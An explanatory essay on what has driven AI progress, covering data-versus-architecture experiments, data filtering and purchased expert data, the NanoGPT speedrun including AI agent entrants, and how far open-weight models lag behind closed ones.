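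Some of the largest open models are also hybrids. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which is mostly recurrent, has 2.8 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026). According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, it came just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks when it appeared in July 2026. Nobody can say how much the recurrent layers contributed, because there is no version of K3 that uses attention throughout to compare it with.

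Dropping attention altogether has been less successful. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that a hybrid had a lower loss than a pure transformer at every compute budget tested, even with full attention in only one of every eight layers. But a network with only linear attention, a closely related fixed-memory design, was worse at retrieving information. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this on at least some tasks, where even exponentially more linear layers add little to what a few full attention layers can do. The Chinese developer MiniMax used linear attention in most layers of its M1 model, but *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) reports that its successor, M2, returned to full attention in every layer.

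## Experiments that separate better data from better models

Most of these comparisons trained both designs on the same text. This isolates the effect of the design but leaves out the gains from choosing better text, which statistical estimates count as better methods. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, that a large part of the progress came from better text.

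His main example was Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its architecture and training method are practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2, he wrote, but it performs vastly better because it was trained on more data, much closer to the tasks that people test. He compared this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child drilled for an exam since birth will beat an equally gifted child who has had no preparation. Llama 2 probably still does better on subjects that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

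The comparison doesn't separate the effect of data from that of compute, because training on more text also takes more compute, and Millidge admitted that he was relying on experience rather than detailed evidence. He proposed training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on datasets from both years, with the same compute, to see whether the change in architecture or the change in data mattered more. He said he would bet heavily on the data.

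### Seven years of models and seven years of data

In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an experiment of this kind. The researchers chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a far larger web crawl, and its makers used a classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

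The training runs used between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. The models had learned from different text, so comparing their losses would have been unfair. The researchers instead compared their average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold compute-equivalent gain, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

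The newer datasets did better because of the text they contain, not because they are much larger. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP would train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText already has about 9 billion.

### Whether the two gains are independent

The researchers concluded that the gains from data and models are mostly independent. They gave each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points, and the sums explained 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. If compute gains were independent in the same way, they would multiply, but they don't come close to multiplying.

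| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data only | 1.51 | 12 |
| Newer model recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 1.87 | 44 |
| Both, as measured | 1.57 | 15 |

Noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if both separate gains were at the bottom of their error ranges, their product would be 26, which is above 20, the top of the joint gain's range. But these ranges cover only one standard deviation, and the researchers think the true uncertainty about the model recipes is larger.

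When two improvements are combined, their score gains can add up exactly while the combined compute gain is smaller than the product of the separate ones. This can happen because a tenfold increase in compute can add a different number of points for the combination. Suppose new data add 6 points to a score, a new recipe adds 3, and the two together add 9. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points, these gains are equivalent to 10, 3.2 and 32 times as much compute, and they multiply as expected. But if the combination makes better use of extra compute, so that a tenfold increase adds 8 points, its 9-point lead is equivalent to only 10^(9/8), or about 13, times as much compute. This may be what happened, though the results don't settle it.

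Adding the 2025 recipe to the 2025 data gave only about a 1.25-fold gain (15/12), while adding the data to the recipe gave about a 4-fold gain (15/3.7). Averaging over both orders, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image models, attributes about 70% of the total gain to data on a logarithmic scale. Data therefore contribute more whichever change comes first, but the two contributions overlap more than the 88% suggests.

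### What a small experiment leaves out

Every recipe in the experiment used a transformer. The experiment therefore didn't measure the largest architectural gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, the step from the LSTM to the transformer, which happened before 2019. The newest recipe doesn't use mixture of experts, and the experiment didn't cover reasoning training. So the result compares how much people improved the transformer between 2019 and 2025 with how much they improved its training data.

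The runs were also tiny, with about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and the researchers themselves doubt that the ratio would hold at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal, whereas a large one can absorb nearly everything. They also think that model research was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As runs grow, corrections to the parameters can blow up or vanish, chips can run out of memory, and training can become too slow. An improvement that prevents these problems in a huge run may do nothing for a small run that never had them, so this experiment would not measure its value. The experiment seems to me a good test of Millidge's claim about refinements, but a poor basis for a general verdict on architecture.

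The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a broad collection that includes medical papers, patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because much of its material doesn't help with multiple-choice questions in plain English. Newer datasets had an advantage because their makers often chose text by checking what raised scores on similar tests. The MIT experiments and the estimates by Ho and colleagues used loss instead, so their totals don't have to include a 12-fold gain in test scores.

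In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes reaches a similar figure for data by a rougher method. He considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He guesses that this 600-fold saving could break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from tuning software to the chips, and 8-fold from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

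Comparisons between finished models rarely show whether better data or better methods made the difference. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader disputed Byrnes's claims, saying that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense test. The reader took this as a sign of better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books. Either could be right, because nobody has trained Gopher on the other models' text.

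### Choosing text with the model held fixed

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the training data by fixing the training recipe at each model size and varying only the text. They started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran 416 experiments to find out which parts to keep.

The best filter they tried was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages, and kept the 10% of pages it rated highest. The choice of good examples made a large difference. A network with 7 billion parameters trained on the filtered pages scored 35.7 on a group of 22 tasks when the good examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple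 explanations.

Human judgements of quality and the number of links to a page were both poor guides to which text makes good training data. Adding books, Wikipedia and scientific papers improved weaker datasets but made the best one slightly worse.

The team's final model, a standard transformer with 7 billion parameters, answered 64% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute, got 66%. Leaked test questions don't seem to be the reason, since removing the ones the team detected from the training text of a smaller run didn't lower that run's score.

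### More compute, less need for filters

Li and colleagues found that the best datasets for small models were usually also the best for larger ones. But they drew the larger models' training data from a larger pool, so good text never ran short. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) kept the pool the same size and increased the compute.

Their smallest pool was a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The strictest of their five filters left only 2.1% of it, or about 14 million tokens, which a long training run would repeat many times. The unfiltered pool gave the worst results with little compute, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training.

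Large models even benefited from text whose words the researchers had shuffled. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a large model can apparently learn from that without picking up the scrambled word order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network, unlike a small one, has room to handle bad text in parts that don't interfere with the rest. They still expect false statements to do harm, but in a brief check of four subjects, pages supporting the right answer were at least ten times as common as those contradicting it.

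This is good evidence against assuming that the 12-fold gain from data also applies to the largest models, but it doesn't mean that filtering is already obsolete. Mohri and colleagues project that their full 240-trillion-token archive would start to beat a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. They extrapolated this from pools of at most 10 billion tokens. Filters still help at moderate scales. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tests than models trained on a random selection.

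### Text that developers make or buy

Filtering can only draw on existing text, and most of the datasets in the crossed experiment are selections from the same crawl. Developers can add new text by having a model write it (synthetic data) or by paying people to write it.

Synthetic data often start from something a person wrote. For Kimi K2, an earlier model, Moonshot had a language model reword passages about mathematics and general knowledge. Training on the reworded passages worked better than training on the originals several times. Distillation can save far more compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance for about 3% of its training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so it is better evidence about the compute needed to catch up with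 an existing model than about the compute needed to build a leading one.

Ho isn't sure such techniques explain enough of the apparent progress in methods, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast improvement.

Paid experts supply data that the web lacks. Programmers have left a detailed public record of their work, including code that a computer can run and check, but petroleum engineers haven't. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese report on the data supplier Handshake, describes how the company finds people who have done such a job, recreates their files and software, and works with them to write tasks and marking rules. AI models then practise in these imitation workplaces.

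*Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article in The Verge, cites rough estimates that AI laboratories were spending over $10 billion a year on data, nearly all of it from about five companies. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that the supplier Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that build AI models. About two-thirds went to the contractors who did the work. Lawyers can earn up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Chinese laboratories also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with them.

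Compute still costs much more. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spending is also an imperfect measure of value, because a company may pay for data that turn out to be useless. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that buyers now train models with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data are a mess. They keep buying after these tests, which is better evidence that the data are valuable than the amount they spend, though they don't publish the results.

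Millidge saw all this as a return to the expert systems of the 1980s, when programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. Now specialists provide worked examples and a network learns from them. He took the need for so much effort as a sign that the models still lack some essential ability to learn. Others replied that a company could still automate a great many jobs by repeatedly finding a missing skill and building practice tasks for it, especially if models can apply some of what they learn to tasks they never practised.

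### More content or a better way to learn

Expert data are clearly content in Hanson's sense, and each new profession needs its own. Synthetic data are content too, although much of their production relies on compute.

Filtering is harder to classify, because it adds no new text. The gain comes from training on a small, well-chosen part of what is available. If a model selected its own training text, most people would call that a better method of learning, and it seems arbitrary to call it something else just because engineers make the selection beforehand. The results from Mohri and colleagues also suggest that filtering is closer to a better method than to better data. Given enough compute, a large network gains more from the unfiltered text than from the selection, so a filter mostly does sorting that the network could otherwise do during training.

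If filtering counts as a method, much of the 12-fold gain no longer supports Hanson's view, but it supports Yudkowsky's only weakly. Learning from good examples is not a new idea. Li and colleagues had to try hundreds of combinations to find out which examples to use, how strict a threshold to set and how to extract text from web pages. Hanson expected this kind of accumulated detail to matter, although these details concern how to learn rather than facts about the world.

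## What public training contests show about small improvements

Developers rarely publish a log of how much each small change helped, but open training contests require one. The best documented is the NanoGPT speedrun, which the machine learning researcher Keller Jordan set up in 2024. Contestants compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text in the shortest time, using eight NVIDIA H100 chips (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%. Contestants can change almost anything except the text. Because training times and losses vary between runs, they must also submit enough runs to show that their result isn't luck.

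Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote the starting program, which reproduced the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) in 45 minutes. The evaluation group METR (2026) counted 82 records up to April 2026, including Karpathy's. The latest documented record, from June 2026, is 77.5 seconds, about 35 times faster than his.

### Which changes mattered

The table sorts two sets of changes by type. The first set comes from Jordan's log for May 2024 to January 2025, when the record time fell from 45 minutes to 2.9. Each record is listed under its main change. The second set contains 16 changes from 2025, with rough time savings taken from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

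| Type of change | Speed-up, records 2 to 21 | Seconds saved, 16 later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3.4-fold | 10.5 |
| Software | 1.8-fold | 7.5 |
| Optimiser | 1.4-fold | 1 |
| Numerical precision | 1.1-fold | 0.5 |
| Data handling | None | 4.5 |
| Training settings and mixed changes | 1.5-fold | 4 |
| Total | 15.3-fold | 28 |

"Architecture" here means adjustments to a transformer, such as extra connections between layers. Data handling means only how the program cuts up and loads the text, because the rules forbid choosing better text. Some records could go in more than one row. Record 12 alone gave a 1.4-fold gain by adopting a new software library that made a different pattern of attention practical.

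Hans Gundlach, who led the MIT experiments on older and newer architectures, also found that architecture contributed most. But Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that nearly all the time saved came from doing less arithmetic, with everything else giving only about a 1.1-fold speedup. This is compatible with a larger figure for software, because some software changes only recovered speed lost to other improvements. Record 6, for example, spread a new optimiser's extra calculations across the eight chips.

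That optimiser, Muon, is the contest's best-known invention. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. For each matrix of parameters, the usual change is strong in a few directions and weak in most others, and Muon makes the strengths roughly equal. It does this by repeatedly applying the formula

p(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

to each strength *x*. Five rounds turn strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.68 and 0.71. An exact calculation would be too slow to be useful, but this shortcut adds less than 2% to the training time. Jordan reports that Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each token as the standard optimiser. The shortcut adapts a method from 1933, and a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested using it for this purpose, so even this invention relied heavily on older ideas.

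### A few large gains, then many small ones

The gains were quite concentrated. Five of the first 81 improvements account for nearly half of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and all five came in the first six months. If the gains follow the power law Hanson guessed, this corresponds to an exponent α of about 1.4, which is closer to the 1.1 that would support Yudkowsky's view than to the 3 that would support Hanson's. The comparison is rough because several of the largest records combined separate changes.

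Most of the large gains came from existing ideas. METR (2026) analyzed the first 77 records, using an AI coding assistant to help sort them by origin. Techniques imported from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and inventions made in the contest 1.6-fold. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. METR also judged that shallow and moderately difficult changes produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold total, leaving a factor of about 1.5 for deeper changes.

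These figures measure how hard it was to improve the contest's program, not how hard it was to discover the techniques. A contestant who adopts someone else's library makes a shallow contribution, even if the library took years of sophisticated work. The contest therefore can't show how many deep insights went into the techniques early winners imported.

The starting program also makes progress look faster than it was. Its software was already well optimised, but it used a model design from 2019, so contestants could add five years of published improvements in a few months. A 31-fold gain in under two years is more than sixfold a year, but Gundlach gets about 1.6-fold a year when he measures progress from GPT-2's release in 2019.

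Progress after January 2025 is more informative because contestants had already imported many of the easy improvements. From record 19 to record 82, training time fell by 57%. No single record contributed more than 8%, and the average was a little over 1%. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, and that the time required stayed surprisingly stable while the program roughly doubled in speed.

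Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. One contestant told METR about spending three days on about 30 ideas, one of which worked and saved 3.1%. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described dozens of failed experiments by a team of Yale students before a change that saved 0.6 seconds. Larger savings were still possible. *New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) reported a saving of 5.6 seconds, nearly all of it from one idea, which gives the model an extra learned vector for each pair of neighbouring tokens.

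This later stage looks much like the progress Hanson described, with many small improvements that contestants share and build on. But it didn't take a large community. Ten of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speed-up. METR estimates that the whole effort took about 1,650 hours, less than a year's work for one person. The estimate leaves out the research behind the imported ideas and probably understates the time spent thinking.

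The speedrun measures each change on top of all the earlier ones, so its total already accounts for any overlap between them. This is an advantage over testing components separately, which can overstate their combined effect, as the MIT experiments showed.

### Whether the gains survive at larger scale

By the usual rule for counting compute, the January 2025 version used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than 1/500,000 of GPT-3's training compute. Jordan agrees that some of the techniques, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, probably won't work in much larger models.

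Jordan tested an October 2024 version on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched GPT-2's score on a common-sense test at 40% of the cost of Karpathy's baseline. The same version had trained the small model at least 3.4 times as fast as its baseline, so it kept much of its advantage on a model twelve times as large. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is based on a test score and the other on loss. Gundlach likewise found slightly larger gains in small models than in bigger ones.

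Developers have since used Muon in very large models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and another Chinese model, GLM-4.5. A small contest can therefore produce an improvement that matters at the frontier, but we can't tell from one success how many of the other changes would also help in models that large.

The contest could also miss the most important kind of improvement, ideas that only help in much larger runs. Everyone trains a small transformer to the same loss, so such an idea would never set a record. The results also don't show the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, because every entry starts with a transformer.

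A contest's rules affect which ideas do well. Q Labs' Slowrun contest fixes the amount of data and rewards the lowest loss. It has separate tracks for different compute budgets, including an unlimited one, and contestants' approaches vary significantly between tracks.

### GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's nanochat, the project behind Byrnes's 600-fold figure, has the broader goal of matching the full-sized GPT-2 as cheaply as possible, and it allows better training text. In January 2026, Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after about three hours of training on eight H100s (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI trained the original in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. The cost had fallen from about $43,000 to $73, or 2.5-fold a year. *NanoChat*, a summary of the project, gives a later cost of about $48.

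*Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) credits hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't give a figure for each. Applying Byrnes's guesses from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* one after another gives the following results.

| Source of saving | Factor | Cost after this step | Share of the saving, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | $7,170 | 28% |
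| Better learning methods | 5 | $1,430 | 25% |
| Software tuning | 2.5 | $570 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | $72 | 33% |

Only the hardware figure is based on a measured trend. Byrnes used an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, which compounds to about sixfold over seven years.

Gundlach's estimates suggest a different split. He thinks better text, in the same quantity, made training only two to four times as efficient. Other apparent gains from data came from using it better, since OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times. If better data contributed a factor of 3 instead of 8, and the hardware and software factors stayed the same, better learning methods would have to contribute about 13 instead of 5. The total is much more reliable than any estimate of how much each factor contributed.

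In 2024 Karpathy reproduced the full-sized GPT-2 for $672, also on H100s. Within two years the cost had fallen a further ninefold, to $73, and little of that fall can be due to better chips. The ninefold figure is approximate because Karpathy judged the two models by different tests. He said that many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun, which is further evidence that some of the speedrun's small gains carry over to models more than ten times as large.

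### AI agents as contestants

AI agents began to set speedrun records in late 2025. By March 2026 the official log listed four records credited jointly to a human and an AI system built for research. METR considered none of the four ideas deep, but found them similar to recent human contributions. One system, Station, discovered that a setting in the program had no effect, a mistake people had missed for months.

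In June 2026 the company Recursive reported that its automated research system had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) also describes a related contest, based on nanochat, to train the best small model in five minutes. The system matched the quality of Karpathy's original automated run about 1.3 times faster than the best entry from a community of people and their agents. Its best solutions combined changes to the architecture, optimiser, attention and software rather than relying on one trick.

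The results of METR's own tests were less impressive. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including chip time, to improve the March 2026 record. Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the two oldest models only found changes that looked good by chance. At METR's estimated rate for human work, a 1.5% improvement would cost about $3,750. That figure leaves out chip time, though, and the agents probably ran far more experiments than they needed. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

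In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the computing company Prime Intellect tested Claude and Codex agents on another track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. The agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The best run needed 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents could read other contestants' work, and depended on it to keep improving. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

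In August 2026 the company repeated the experiment with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record by then was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%, though results varied considerably between runs of the same model.

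Most of the models found similar ideas, and the best models succeeded by testing those ideas more carefully. After each improvement, they checked whether earlier changes still helped and removed those that didn't. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes where each change made the program worse on its own but the two together improved it.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, so recombining and tuning ideas much like those already published was enough to close most of the gap between the starting program and the human record. This supports Hanson's view of how this kind of progress works. Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and couldn't tell whether it reflected a limit of the models or the narrowness of the contest.

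## How quickly rival labs matched each new capability

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether an improvement made in one AI project would reach the others. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun publish their code, so each starts from everyone else's latest improvements, but the companies that build the leading models have commercial reasons to keep theirs secret.

Yudkowsky expected most improvements to stay with the project that made them. The projects he had seen at conferences all had different designs, and he thought an AI could modify its own source code far more easily than it could sell the modification to an AI with different code. He thought abstract insights could spread, such as a new general algorithm for a task many minds perform, but added that only a few algorithms had ever come into general use. Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts out in a wide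 variety of styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converges on an accepted design. Competitors then make small variations on that design, and those who stick with odd standards tend to become marginal.

AI designs have converged, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores this prediction for Hanson, pointing out that an improvement to the transformer now helps with speech, text and images. By 2011 Yudkowsky had acknowledged that chess programs benefited from shared techniques. In his defence, he was assuming that designs would stay incompatible, and he was mainly discussing AIs that trade with each other, whereas people carry improvements between today's labs. But the sharing of general algorithms, which he treated as an exception, has become routine.

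### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure how far a follower is behind by looking up when a leader first had the follower's current score. If the follower scores *s*, then

lag = (date the follower reached *s*) − (date a leader first reached *s* or more)

Most published estimates treat closed models as the leaders and open-weight models as the followers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot released Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November.

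The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The start and end dates used to measure a lag are partly a matter of choice. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), customers could use Kimi through Moonshot's own service from 23 October. Counting from that date makes the lag 52 days. Scores also rise in steps, because a leading lab's score changes only when it releases a new model. A follower that narrowly beats an old leading model therefore counts as level with the next one, even if the next one is much better.

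The choice of benchmark affects the measured lag more. Willison reports that Kimi scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, two points ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Followers seem to do best on tests they can prepare for, so public tests probably understate how far behind they are.

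Open models tend to be further behind in cybersecurity than on broader measures of ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months, while open models averaged four months behind on Epoch's combined index of many abilities between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For example, The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did as well on 70 security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February.

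### From GPT-3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best-documented early case is GPT-3. Ben Cottier studied it and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published in 2022. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta replicated GPT-3 with OPT-175B, which it shared with researchers in May 2022. The independent research group EleutherAI also tried to replicate GPT-3 but hadn't succeeded by the time of the study.

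OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which it reported to be about as good. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* compares GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 on a combination of four tests, where 100 is the best result of the period. GPT-4o scored 95.5, and DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024.

| Leader | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind), December 2020 | 7 months |
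| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta), May 2022 | 23 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), July 2024 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 7 months |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Ergo (Amazon), December 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), November 2026 | 2 months |

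The rows are based on different tests, so they show only a rough trend. Open models used to take well over a year to catch up, but since late 2024 they have usually taken two to seven months.

Individual figures can be misleading. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release, counting from the launch of GPT-4o. But Llama scored 86 on SemiAnalysis' tests, well short of GPT-4o, so the short lag probably reflects the rule that a follower counts as level with the next leader. Raschka's chart also begins in May 2024, so it could not have shown a much longer lag for a model released that July.

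*How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap it records. In January DeepSeek released R1, made by adding reasoning training to V3's base model, and Raschka puts R1 only 130 days behind. The two estimates use different indices, but the pretrained model was the same, so the reasoning training probably explains most of the reduction in the gap.

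A lag in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is, because the same lag leaves followers with more to catch up on when leaders improve faster. In October 2025 Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, which corresponded to a gap in ability about as large as that between o3 and GPT-5. The four-month lag of early 2026 corresponded to a slightly larger gap, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

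### Models that nobody outside has seen

Except for Gopher's, the dates in the table are release or announcement dates, and a lab may have had a model for months before then. The lag between finished models is

true lag = public lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

Raschka notes that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, and Moonshot had finished Kimi on the day it went online, the true lag would be nearly four months. Open-weight developers have less reason to delay releasing a finished model, so the public lag figures probably understate how far behind they are.

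Labs that are catching up sometimes keep their progress secret too. DeepMind built Gopher about seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but waited a year to announce it, until December 2021. Outsiders who went by announcements would have thought that DeepMind was 19 months behind. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 about four months earlier than it did, which would make DeepMind's true lag about eleven months.

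### Papers, people and proof that it works

Cottier found that most of the ideas needed to match GPT-3 were public, so a shortage of ideas held back few developers. Computing power was the main obstacle, followed by engineering expertise. The factors that helped most were publicity about what GPT-3 could do, free or subsidised computing power from sponsors, and open-source tools for training large models.

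DeepMind and Google's AI labs already had the chips, the data and the engineers. They seem not to have appreciated how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably larger models would improve. OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws showed both. This is the clearest case in the record of well-equipped labs being held back by the lack of one general idea, which they could learn by reading two papers.

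Labs have since become more secretive, as Cottier thought likely. OpenAI published neither the architecture of GPT-4 nor the training method for o1. Yet DeepSeek matched o1 faster than anyone had matched GPT-3. Just knowing that o1 worked probably helped, because a lab has much better reason to keep spending on an approach after early failures if it knows the approach can succeed.

Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them. Dario Amodei and several others who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google. Cottier estimated that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with very large models to build something like GPT-3, including experience diagnosing training runs that had gone wrong. Much of that knowledge isn't in any paper. The effect of hiring is hard to separate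 from everything else a company does, and none of the lag estimates isolates it.

Rivals might also have made the same discoveries independently. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and its scaling laws secret, another group would have found one or the other about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement, but it suggests that other groups were close to finding these ideas. Reasoning training looks similar. DeepSeek had its algorithm before OpenAI announced o1, and Moonshot described its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week that DeepSeek released R1. But both companies had seen o1 by then, so neither result was fully independent.

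### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation lets a company benefit from a rival's work without knowing how the rival did it. In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models aggressively and on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in AsiaOne, reports that American officials had warned at talks in Chengdu in July that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

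Distillation isn't illegal, and developers outside China use it too, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction is that a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

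A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and both sides have an interest in their own version. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much worse the Chinese models would be without it.

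DeepSeek's experiments showed that smaller models can gain a lot from distillation, in this case training on R1's solutions. But copied answers can't easily explain R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning, without any worked solutions. A model that only imitated Fable 5.1 also shouldn't outscore it, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on one of the two indices, though Moonshot could have learned from several models at once.

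American companies also benefit from Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. They can download the weights, so they don't need to collect the models' answers.

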